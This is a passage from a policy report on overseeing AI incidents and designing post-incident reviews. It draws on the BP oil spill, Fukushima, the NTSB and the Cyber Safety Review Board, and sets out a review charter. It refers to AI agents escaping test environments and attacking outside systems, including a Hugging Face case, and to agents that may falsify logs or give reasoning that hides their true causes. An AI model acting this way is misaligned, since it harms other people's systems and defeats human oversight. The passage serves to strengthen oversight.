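| June 15 | The same group, with the energy secretary's team | 35,000–60,000 |

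The group later concluded that more than 60,000 barrels a day had been leaking in the period covered by BP's early estimates. The official total was 4.9 million barrels.

Another draft by the commission's staff, *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, traces where the early figures came from. The 1,000-barrel figure appears to have come from BP without supporting documentation. The 5,000-barrel figure came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), who emailed a single page to warn that the flow was several times higher than 1,000. The government used his figure for a month, even though he called it very rough and it left out one of the two known leaks.

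On May 12, BP released 30 seconds of video of the main leak. Within a day, three academics used it to produce estimates far above the official one. BP replied that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, BP's own engineers were using sophisticated methods around this time and getting much higher figures than the company gave Congress.

The flow mattered to BP because the Clean Water Act set civil penalties of up to $1,000 per barrel, or $3,000 for gross negligence, before adjustment for inflation. At 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days, the spill would have totaled 435,000 barrels, with a maximum penalty of $435 million, or $1.3 billion for gross negligence. At 4.9 million barrels, the maximum was $4.9 billion, or $14.7 billion for gross negligence. At trial years later, the government claimed that about 4.2 million barrels had reached the sea,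 after subtracting the oil BP had captured, and BP claimed 2.45 million. In 2015, the judge set the figure at 3.19 million, and BP agreed to a civil penalty of $5.5 billion.

BP had by then pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, for which a court sentenced it to pay $4 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*. The department reported that BP admitted a senior executive had withheld documents from Congress and manipulated internal estimates to make the flow look smaller. Skadden's *BP's Settlement With DOJ* (2012) notes that this executive was BP's second-highest representative in the joint command. He was accused of distorting the central estimate in a response he was helping to run. In 2015, a judge dismissed the charge that he had obstructed Congress and a jury acquitted him of lying to investigators, but the company's admissions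 still stand.

The government was also slow to publish alarming numbers, although it had no per-barrel fine to avoid. Its expert group published only the lower bounds of one team's May estimates, even though several of the team's members had upper bounds above 50,000 barrels a day. The commission's staff also heard that the White House budget office had refused to let NOAA publish its worst-case models.

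Responders insisted that they had been preparing for the worst case, so the low figures had not slowed the cleanup. The staff could not show otherwise, though they thought a better estimate might have brought in national resources sooner. The damage to public trust is easier to see. Allen wrote that people did not believe BP would put the environment ahead of its shareholders, and that many state and local officials rejected the legal arrangement altogether. BP made this worse in May by giving four states $25 million each, outside the joint command. Some of the money paid for floating barriers, which left fewer for the places where the command thought they would help most.

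On June 13, a team led by Energy Secretary Steven Chu had BP install a pressure sensor in the cap over the well. The readings pointed to a flow of about 60,000 barrels a day, the best estimate made during the spill. Chu's scientists had started as advisers, but by then they were reviewing BP's plans before Allen approved them, and they eventually gained a veto. BP kept doing the work, but the government finally had its own measurement and people who could interpret it.

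For an AI incident, the equivalent would be direct access to the developer's logs from the first day. The academics' quick estimates also suggest that officials should release usable data early, where it is safe, because people they did not think to contact may have the right expertise.

### Collusion at Fukushima

Government supervision helps little if the supervisor shares the company's interests. In March 2011, a loss of electricity disabled cooling at the Fukushima nuclear plant. In July 2012, the Japanese parliament's independent commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission also found that regulators had told power companies they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity, and had then asked the companies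 to write the justification.

TEPCO also decided when to call the accident a meltdown. Its own manual defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of a reactor's core. Within three days, its data showed damage above that level, but TEPCO did not confirm the meltdowns until May. In 2016, a panel appointed by the company found that its president had told staff not to use the word. A written definition is not enough if the company alone decides whether an event meets it.

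### When companies police one another

American nuclear companies had a reason to be stricter with each other. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects every plant about every two years with teams that include staff from other companies. INPO grades the plants and shares the results privately with the industry's chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the grades to help set premiums. In a 1994 book, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because another serious accident could turn the public against all of them.

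INPO's best-known success also shows the limits of peer pressure, which worked only after a regulator stepped in. INPO spent years warning the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, without much effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's executives were to blame, and its leaders left within months. INPO and the regulator both failed to catch a later danger in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

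AI developers are hostages of each other in Rees's sense, since one company's disaster could bring restrictions on all of them. But the nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so helping a neighbour cost them no customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and they guard their methods closely. If one has to take its model offline, its rivals gain business the same day. An AI version of INPO could probably share warnings and inspect basic controls, but it would be a poor judge of when one of its members may bring a model back online.

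### Dependence in the AI industry

**Evaluators need the developer's permission to see the evidence**, even when they are unpaid, as METR was at OpenAI. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back, even if nobody has threatened that. Evaluators who depend on developers for income have more to lose. Irregular, the contractor connected to test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google, would be investigating its own clients and itself if it reviewed those breaches. Laws requiring outside audits would reduce this dependence. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat such proposals in states including Massachusetts.

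**Rivals have mixed motives.** A competitor's engineers may be the only outsiders able to understand a failed training run within hours. But they could also learn valuable secrets, and their employer would benefit from a long shutdown. A rival with the same weakness might instead play down the failure as bad luck. During the oil spill, the government needed other oil companies' experts despite similar conflicts. Rivals are most useful for answering narrow technical questions, such as whether a proposed fix would block a known escape route, because a second expert can check the answer.

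**Responders may use the same supplier's AI.** The outside review at OpenAI and Anthropic's own search both relied on the developer's models, and models from one family may share blind spots. The supplier can also restrict or withdraw the tool, as Hugging Face's responders found. If a government orders a model offline while its own cyber defenders are using it to trace the incident, they will lose access too. They need a second supplier, or an open-weight model they have already tested on their own machines.

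**Governments may be promoting the industry.** The agency that approved BP's spill plan also collected royalties from offshore drilling. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* points out that the US government wants American developers to stay ahead of China and has so far relied on their promises to police themselves. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The department can still be tough on developers, as it was when it forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. But an official who has praised a company as a national asset may hesitate to announce that its product is out of control.

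### Planning for the backlash

In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately preparing for how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months.

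According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believed regulation could not pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a first disaster. The planners assumed Democrats would gain power in the November midterms and move quickly to shut AI down. They also expected obstacles, including a Congress that understood little about the technology, an economy that depended on AI construction, and open-weight models that anyone could already download.

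An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises" for a range of scenarios and does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The account rests largely on unnamed sources, and it does not show that the companies neglect containment. Any large company has good reason to think about how politicians might react to a disaster, and members of Congress do need to learn about AI before they have to legislate in a hurry. But during a disaster, Congress would get much of its technical information from companies that had already prepared their case against a shutdown. A company could truthfully tell legislators that switching off every AI system is impractical without mentioning that it could switch off its own.

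Developers could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping lobbyists and communications staff off the incident team, and by having the engineers who brief officials show them the same evidence the team uses. Government scientists should brief Congress separately.

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists existential risks to humanity among its main risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware. A listed developer will worry about what an incident does to its share price, but securities law gives it at least one financial reason to be candid, because it faces penalties if it misleads investors. BP paid $525 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the flow of oil.

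### Separating containment from oversight

The simplest remedy is to let the developer do the technical work while someone else checks it. Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill suggested distinguishing tasks where the company knows more, such as closing the well, from tasks where the government is at least as capable. They also suggested closer oversight wherever the company's wish to limit its liability might conflict with the public interest.

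In an AI incident, the developer would keep the power to stop any agent immediately. An official team would read the logs directly and make its own estimate of the harm. The developer would need that team's agreement to lower the severity level, delete data or restart.

The strongest objection is that overseers who do not understand the system will approve whatever the developer proposes, as the Coast Guard seems to have done in the first days of the spill. Containment and oversight also overlap. For example, leaving an agent running to watch it is a technical choice, but it puts other people's systems at risk. The plan could let the developer decide such cases for the first hour and require the official team's agreement after that. If no qualified official is available, the safe default is to stop the agent.

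The commission's staff mentioned a stronger version but had not fully examined it. American law already requires oil companies to name a person with full authority to carry out a cleanup. That person could be an independent outsider, rather than a company executive, with the power to spend the company's money and direct its staff. An AI developer would object to giving an outsider control of its most valuable systems during a crisis, and the objection would be reasonable if the outsider had never worked there. The appointee would have to join the company's drills and learn its shutdown tools before a crisis.

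### A duty to preserve logs

A law or contract could require developers to pause the deletion of records as soon as they suspect an incident, and to send copies of the key records to an outside custodian. Embarrassing records would then be harder to lose or destroy, and victims would not have to rely on the developer's recollection of events.

Developers can fairly object that the copies would contain trade secrets and customers' data, and that a central store would attract thieves. Digital fingerprints avoid much of this danger. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. The developer could keep its logs and send the custodian a new fingerprint every minute instead of copies. After an incident, investigators would recalculate the fingerprints to check whether anyone had since edited the logs.

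But a fingerprint can't reveal what the developer never recorded, or what an agent falsified before the log was saved. A strict duty to keep records might encourage companies to create fewer of them, so the rule has to specify what to log as well as how long to keep it. The penalty must also be large enough to deter a frontier developer, and a maximum of $200,000, as in Halliburton's case, would be far too small.

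### Choosing experts in advance

A public body could maintain a list of outside experts who have passed security checks, signed confidentiality agreements and learned the developers' systems. After an incident, the body would pick a team from the list, perhaps at random, and the developer would have to let the team in. This would avoid spending the first week negotiating terms and prevent the developer from choosing its own reviewers.

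The list of experts could be out of date within months, because developers keep replacing their models and tools. Small changes to the entry requirements could also change who gets on it. If experts need recent experience inside a frontier developer, the list will consist mostly of people with former colleagues and perhaps shares in the industry. If the rule excludes such people, the team may struggle to interpret the evidence. Regular visits and joint drills would help keep the experts' knowledge current, but dealing with their ties to the industry requires deciding who should be recused.

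### Recusal

A simple rule would bar people from reviewing a company that employs them, has recently employed them, or has given them shares or a job offer. The US Cyber Safety Review Board followed a similar practice when its deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from its inquiry into Microsoft.

A strict rule against conflicts of interest could exclude almost every qualified responder. People who understand frontier training runs mostly learned by working on them, and developers often pay staff partly in shares. Someone who has left one company may now work for its rival, which would give them an interest in blaming their former employer.

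A response team loses less by keeping people with conflicts of interest out of its decisions than by excluding them entirely. An engineer who owns shares in the developer can explain what a log entry means, and someone without a stake can decide what follows from it. American air crash investigations use manufacturers' engineers in much this way. But the person explaining the evidence may steer the person deciding, so the team should publish its members' conflicts and put the most important technical questions to two people with competing interests, such as an engineer from the developer and one working for a victim.

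### Public money and scarce people

Reviewers would be freer to criticise if a public fund paid them. The money could come from a levy on developers, if they had no say in who received it. Oil companies similarly pay into a federal trust fund, which had covered more than $580 million of the Deepwater Horizon response by September 2010, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Players in RAND's economic games reached a related conclusion, and the resulting report recommends that governments build their own capacity to evaluate frontier AI instead of relying on developers' self-reporting.

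Public funding can create a new dependence, since a government that promotes AI could cut the budget of a team that embarrassed it. A levy fixed for several years would make this harder. Reviewers would also need a legal right to access the logs and the model, which funding alone doesn't give them.

The hardest objection to all these remedies is that too few people are both expert and independent. Suppose a serious incident requires six reviewers for eight weeks. Ten evenly spaced incidents a year would take 480 weeks of work, or about 11 full-time people. But five incidents in one month, which is plausible when several companies share a weakness, would need 30 people at once. Even at $370,000 each, OpenAI's top salary for evaluators, 30 people would cost about $11 million a year. That would strain CAISI's budget, but it is very little for an industry that spends hundreds of billions, so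 finding the people would be harder than paying them.

Governments could enlarge the pool of reviewers by sharing them with allied countries and by bringing in engineers from developers for two or three years at a time. Between incidents, reviewers could run unannounced drills and test new models to keep their knowledge current. The engineers would have to sell their shares and stay away from cases involving their last employer. Many would later return to the industry and might be reluctant to offend a future employer, so the permanent staff should make the final decisions. Until that staff exists, a government would do better to send a small team with some declared conflicts of interest and full access to the logs than to wait for a perfectly independent one.

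## How should a post-incident review be designed?

Whoever designs a post-incident review must give reviewers full access to the logs, and must also decide which incidents to review, what witnesses risk by being frank, and who checks a year later whether anything has changed. Two American boards handled these questions differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated transport accidents since 1967. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), loosely modelled on it, completed three reviews before the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

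### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't write aviation rules, run air traffic control or fine anyone. It started inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it a separate agency in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely. Investigators often have to examine the decisions of the department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) too, because it regulates airlines and employs air traffic controllers.

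A major air crash investigation goes through six steps:

1. The NTSB sends a "go-team" of specialists in fields such as engines, aircraft structures and human performance. They set up a command post near the site, most often in a hotel, according to guidance from the NTSB (2024).
2. At the first meeting, the investigators name the "parties", the organisations whose technical staff will help, and form a group for each subject. The FAA is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others.
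3. The groups collect facts and report progress every evening, with no journalists, lawyers or communications staff in the room. Each group's leader then writes a factual report, which the parties check for errors.
4. NTSB staff analyse the facts alone. The parties may submit their own explanations.
5. The NTSB puts the factual material in a public file, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate, and its board members debate the final report in public.
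6. The report gives a probable cause and recommends changes. The NTSB cannot enforce them, but the Transportation Department must answer any addressed to it within 90 days.

Because independent experts are scarce, the party system uses the industry's engineers to establish the facts but excludes them from drawing the conclusions. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. The parties to the investigation included the airline, the Army, the manufacturers and the unions of pilots and controllers, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. Parties can also start fixing a hazard before the final report (Suffern and Birch, 2019).

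Under the NTSB's *The Party System*, a party's representatives may not hold legal or litigation positions or represent claimants or insurers. This helps engineers keep their discussions technical, but it affects the two sides of a later lawsuit unequally, because the manufacturer has its own staff in the investigation from the first day while the families' lawyers have to wait for the public file. RAND researchers studying the system around 2000 warned that the parties' exposure to lawsuits could compromise an investigation, and they urged the NTSB to use more outside experts.

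The NTSB can remove a party that withholds information or disrupts the work. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system because Tesla had published information before investigators had checked it. Tesla said it had already decided to leave. An AI developer that published its own explanation during a review could face the same penalty, but this would deter developers only if reviewers could continue without their help.

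The law also makes the final report inadmissible in court, according to NTSB slides published by the National Academies, so a jury in a damages case never hears the board's view of the cause. This keeps the board from deciding lawsuits. Lawyers can generally use the staff's factual reports, so the people suing still have access to the facts.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and it began work in February 2022. It had 20 members from government and private companies, and CISA managed and funded it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. Greene (2025), who led the White House team that drafted the order and later joined the board, gives his account in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*

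Members with a conflict of interest recused themselves from each review. The others interviewed the companies and agencies involved, collected documents and sent their recommendations to the homeland security secretary through CISA's director. They had no subpoena power, so companies could choose whether to cooperate.

The board's most important review concerned a 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service, in which hackers working for China stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials' accounts. The board concluded in March 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, and it criticised Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft had said publicly in September 2023 that the hackers had probably found a signing key in a file left by a software crash, but it had no evidence that the file contained the key. It corrected the statement only after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

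Greene credits the review with prompting a memo in which Microsoft's chief executive told all staff to put security first. But he worked on the review, and the memo doesn't prove that fewer hackers got in. Still, the case shows that persistent outsiders can learn a lot without a subpoena, at least from a company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill.

The board had weaknesses in its membership and its choice of cases. Many members worked in the technology industry, so recusals were frequent, and the board could not easily add voting members to replace recused ones. Experts who testified to Congress wanted a clear "process for recusal", MeriTalk reported. Biden's order had told the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered federal agencies through a software update, but it reviewed a flaw in the Log4j software instead.

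Greene considers the board's link with CISA perhaps the biggest mistake. In late 2024, while CISA was helping telecom companies expel the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon, the board opened a review of the same intrusion. Companies worried that whatever they told CISA's responders would reach the reviewers. Greene spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not, and he was astonished that companies were more comfortable confiding in criminal investigators.

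The Cyber Safety Review Board never finished its review of Salt Typhoon. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory boards, including the AI Safety and Security Board (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). The memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). In February, a nominee for deputy secretary promised to bring the Cyber Safety Review Board back "at the right time", but Just Security (2025) reported no sign of new members by July. A president can dismiss an advisory board's members in a day, which is a good reason to establish an AI review board by statute.

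Members of Congress have proposed two successors. Senator Edward Markey's bill of September 2026 would create an independent, non-regulatory board with subpoena power, public reports and a voluntary system for anonymised near-miss reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* says the bill would cover cases in which AI models escape a test environment and reach live systems, which developers now largely investigate themselves.

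A Republican and a Democrat introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in the House on November 18, after a series of technology outages. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the bill's board would sit inside CISA, open each review by majority vote, and have no power to enforce rules or assign liability. Placing the board inside CISA would recreate the problem that made telecom companies nervous in 2024. Markey's design is better on this point, and the subpoena power it includes would matter most when a developer refuses to cooperate.

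### From trigger to follow-up

A review should start automatically once an incident reaches an agreed severity, such as an agent entering an outside company's systems. If members vote on each case, they will be tempted to skip the ones that embarrass their friends, so they should be able to vote only to add cases. Greene would take on a review only if it is likely to produce tangible improvements. He has a point about wasted effort, but reviewers can limit it by ending an uninformative case early with a two-page report, and they can't learn from a case they never open. The board also has to hear about incidents. In October 2026, a White House task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for developers to report them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

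Greene also argues that a review should wait until responders have contained the incident, because a cyberattack, unlike a crash, may still be going on when investigators arrive. Staff can preserve evidence during the response without holding interviews. But the developer usually decides when an incident is over, so the rules need a deadline for starting the review.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. The agency would look for the root causes of significant incidents and recommend remedies. Companies would have to report some incidents, and anyone could report others voluntarily. CSET modeled the agency on transport investigation boards, which have long supplied the evidence for new safety measures.

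In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power and pesticides. They support keeping the investigator separate from the regulator. People trust an agency more when it cannot punish them, and a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work. An AI board would also need permanent staff, since members with other jobs cannot read thousands of transcripts. Between incidents, those staff could track the status of past recommendations, as NTSB staff do.

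Greene wants a reconstituted Cyber Safety Review Board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, with officials outside the board approving each use. He expects companies would rarely resist if the board had this power. Investigators of AI failures also need the right to search the logs themselves and run the model, because a power to demand documents is too narrow.

Deadlines involve a trade-off between speed and depth. Annex 13, the international rules for air accident investigations, calls for a final report within 12 months if possible and, if it takes longer, a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Twelve months is too long for AI because the developer may have replaced the model twice by then. A review board could publish the bare facts within 30 days and its conclusions within six months, and correct both if new evidence appears.

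Protected disclosure, in which witnesses give evidence under rules that limit its use against them, should cover what people tell the reviewers but not records that already existed. US patient safety law makes a similar distinction. A hospital can keep its analysis of an error confidential, but it can't withhold a patient's medical record by filing it with that analysis. Without this distinction, a developer could give the board embarrassing emails and then claim in court that they were protected.

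The public should get the full report except for specific passages that would help an attacker, and the board, not the developer, should choose those passages. Each recommendation needs a named recipient, a date and a test of whether it has worked. "Page a human within five minutes when an agent contacts an unapproved address" meets this standard because an evaluator can test it, whereas "Improve monitoring" is too vague for anyone to show that a company hasn't done it.

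Near misses are much more common than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite one estimate from health care that puts the ratio at up to 300 to one. If that ratio held for AI, the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed between July and October 2026 would imply up to 9,000 near misses. A board could not investigate them all, but five colleagues can discuss one in about 18 minutes. Discussing 9,000 would take 13,500 working hours, or seven or eight full-time staff across the industry. The board could then read a random sample and look for causes that several developers share.

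### Learning and blame

Witnesses who might lose their jobs will be guarded in what they say, and so will employers that expect a lawsuit. But victims are entitled to know who was at fault, and the prospect of penalties makes companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study of cybersecurity breaches which found that compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices.

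Few reporting systems try both to find causes and to deal with fault, because the two aims call for different rules. Usually, one inquiry looks for causes, with a promise not to punish, and regulators, courts or police deal with fault separately, using their own evidence. Aviation's near-miss system is the best-known no-blame system. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects reports from pilots and other staff, removes their names and passes on the lessons. With some exceptions, such as crimes, the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

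A promise not to punish isn't always enough. Railways copied aviation's system, again with NASA running it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the system would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and AI companies have almost no unions like those that help run some other aviation programmes.

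Separate inquiries also break down in several situations:

- **Nobody runs the second inquiry.** If a country has no AI regulator with the power to investigate, the no-blame review may be the only official account, and a negligent developer escapes with a list of suggestions.
- **Both inquiries need the same witnesses.** After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, the FBI suspected a crime and for a time kept NTSB investigators from interviewing eyewitnesses. The cause turned out to be an explosion in a fuel tank.
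- **Removing names does not hide anyone.** Thousands of pilots could have sent a given report, but everyone at a developer knows who was on call that night. The witness needs protection from her employer as well as from the government.
- **The public facts are enough to sue.** Wei and Heim warn that fear of litigation can lead firms to keep fewer records on purpose.

Stronger secrecy would make the first of these problems worse, though it would ease some of the others. A better remedy is to fully protect people who make honest mistakes and withdraw protection from anyone who lies, destroys evidence or commits a crime. The board should publish these exceptions in advance and leave prosecution to others. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded their reports from lawsuits. The true effect is probably smaller,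 because saying this in a survey is easier than reporting an incident.

### Do reviews teach?

Psychologists have good evidence that short debriefs help small teams. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 people or teams. Those who debriefed did better by 0.67 standard deviations on average, which means the average debriefed team would outperform about 75 per cent of teams that had not debriefed. The 25 per cent improvement that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli report refers to this move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not to a 25 per cent increase in the work teams got done.

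Excluding three studies with unusually large effects lowers the average to 0.54. Debriefs with a facilitator had about three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. The effect was larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58).

Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found that reviews had an average effect of 0.79. The studies measured attitudes and knowledge as well as performance, and their results varied widely. They also found that reviews worked better when participants had an objective record of what had happened. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found little benefit from aids such as video, so the benefit of a record is less certain than the overall effect. The two analyses draw on overlapping research, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of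 the first.

These results probably apply quite well to an on-call team that talks through a false alarm the next morning, but much less to a national review. The teams in the 2013 analysis had about five members, and a typical debrief took 18 minutes. In 40 of the 46 samples, the task was a simulation. The same people usually did the task, discussed it and soon tried again. A national review takes months, the people who must make changes may never have spoken to the reviewers, and the next incident may involve a different company and model.

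The studies also excluded blame, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only sessions meant for learning, not punishment. After a serious AI failure, lawyers and journalists will be following the review. Evidence for institutions like the NTSB will always be weaker than evidence for debriefs, because nobody can randomly assign countries to have one. A board could at least publish how many of its recommendations companies had verifiably carried out and how often the same cause recurred.

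### Recorded but not applied

Emergency services often record the same lessons after successive disasters. Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, found that American responders kept repeating mistakes in areas such as command, communication and planning. Responders identified lessons fairly easily, but the lessons tended to stay with the people who had been there and fade when they left. In 2013, Kevin Pollock reviewed 32 British inquiries into emergencies since 1986 and found the same recurring problems, including poor communication and unclear roles.

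Even an excellent investigator can get stuck at this stage. In July 2026, 18 months after the Potomac collision, the NTSB's chair was still urging Congress to end a standoff over competing safety bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). She could explain in public what needed to change, which put pressure on lawmakers, but the NTSB could not make them agree.

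Many air accident investigations never lead to published lessons. In November 2026, the airlines' trade association, IATA, said that only about half of accidents investigated under international rules get a final report, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). Countries usually say they lack qualified investigators. Some cases are politically sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. China has still not published a final report on a 2022 crash.

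The share of investigations completed depends on which accidents are counted and when. The "half" figure comes from 140 completed investigations out of 268 accidents between 2018 and 2023, a count that IFATCA's *Joint Position Paper* dates to June 2024. IFALPA's *Infographic* (2026) gives a newer count, with completed reports for 63 per cent of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. For fatal accidents between 2020 and 2024, Ryan's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (2026) cites a Flight Safety Foundation figure of 41 per cent. An older count that includes serious incidents was lower, at 160 of 448 (36 per cent), according to ACVFFI (2025), a federation of crash victims' families.

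These are poor results for an industry with decades of practice, a treaty and a one-year target. AI has none of these, and the same two obstacles, too few experts and too much politics, would be at least as serious. A duty to review incidents should therefore come with money for investigators and an automatic public notice when a report is late. Publishing the facts early also lets people learn from an incident even if the final report never appears.

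### Reviewing an AI model's behaviour

Crash investigators can often recover a broken part and test it, but an AI model may fail once and then behave correctly when run again from the same point, because it chooses its words and actions partly at random. Reviewers therefore have to run the model many times from that point to measure how often the failure occurs.

A developer that says it could not reproduce an incident should have to say how many times it tried. If reviewers rerun an incident 20 times and the model never repeats the attack, they can rule out only rates above about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They would need 299 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to rule out one in 1,000. Even that last rate matters at the scale on which developers now work. If 1,200 agents run independently and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking,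 there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will.

The reruns are informative only if their conditions match those of the original incident. The developer has to preserve the model, its test environment, and the agent's instructions, settings and tools. When agents worked together, reviewers also need the messages each one received. The match will never be exact, since an outside website may have changed and small hardware differences can alter a model's output. For an attack by hundreds of agents, it makes more sense to replay key moments than to restage the whole event. Any rerun needs strong isolation because the aim is to make a model repeat something dangerous.

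Most current models also write out their reasoning, but this text is more like a witness statement than a cockpit voice recording, because it may leave out what actually caused the model's behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation that relied too heavily on such text. Reviewers should compare the written reasoning with what the agent did and with a log that the agent could not edit. They can then change one fact at a time to see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic's researchers did.

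Wei and Heim note that sharing security flaws is risky, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is essential for learning. The public version of a report can usually explain the human and organisational causes in full. For example, reporting that the on-call engineer did not know she could stop the test helps other developers without helping attackers. The technical method can go in a restricted annex.

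### A model review charter

The charter below assumes that a statutory board exists, although developers could agree to most of it by contract. The right-hand column applies each rule to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

| Rule | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| **Trigger.** A review is automatic if an agent enters an outside system, if model weights may have left the developer, or if staff cannot stop an agent. The board may add cases but not skip any. | Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 meets the first condition, before anyone knows whose agents they were. |
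| **Start.** The developer stops deleting records at the first suspicion. The review opens after containment, and no later than 14 days after investigators identify the developer. | OpenAI preserves everything from July 19. The review opens on July 30, the day after OpenAI shut down the last copy it had missed. |
| **Reviewers.** The board's staff lead and do the analysis. Engineers from the companies involved help to establish facts. Lawyers, lobbyists and communications staff stay out. | OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog send engineers. |
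| **Scope.** The review runs from the first related warning to the last repair, and includes decisions by managers. | It starts with the agents' messages in the spring and covers the decisions to continue testing on June 27 and to restart on July 7. |
| **Access.** Reviewers may search the logs, run the model in isolation and issue subpoenas. | Reviewers do both kinds of technical work themselves. METR and Redwood could do neither. |
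| **Protection.** Nobody may use an interview in a lawsuit or to discipline the witness, unless she lied, destroyed evidence or committed a crime. Existing records get no protection. | The on-call staff can explain June 27 freely. Hugging Face can still ask a court for OpenAI's logs. |
| **Deadlines.** The board publishes the facts within 30 days and its conclusions within six months. If it is late, it explains why every month. | The facts are due on August 29, 2026, and the conclusions on January 30, 2027. |
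| **Publication.** The board alone decides what to withhold, and gives a reason and an expiry date for each omission. | The public learns what staff knew and when. Details of unpatched flaws wait for a fix. |
| **Follow-up.** Every recommendation has a recipient, a date and a test. The recipient replies within 90 days, and the board runs the test within a year. | The board sets off an unannounced alarm to see whether staff pause the activity within 30 minutes. |
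| **Near misses.** The developer debriefs each one within a week, and the board reads a random sample. | The board samples OpenAI's other test alarms since the spring and looks for the same pattern. |

The first deadline is demanding but realistic, because METR and Redwood published their findings on August 26. Their questions were narrower, so a board would need more than three investigators. The interviews about the June 27 decision would probably be the most valuable part, since the published reviews left the reasons for it largely unexplained. They would also be the hardest to protect, because only a few people were on call and OpenAI knows who they are.

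## Should plans and reviews be required by law?

The review charter is written for a board created by statute, but as of December 2026 the United States had no such board for AI. Several states and the European Union require developers to report some incidents to an authority. These laws require much less planning than reporting, and almost no outside investigation.

### What existing laws require

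California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way.

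| Law | Covered incident | Deadline | Duty to have a response plan | Duty to investigate causes | Outside review | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
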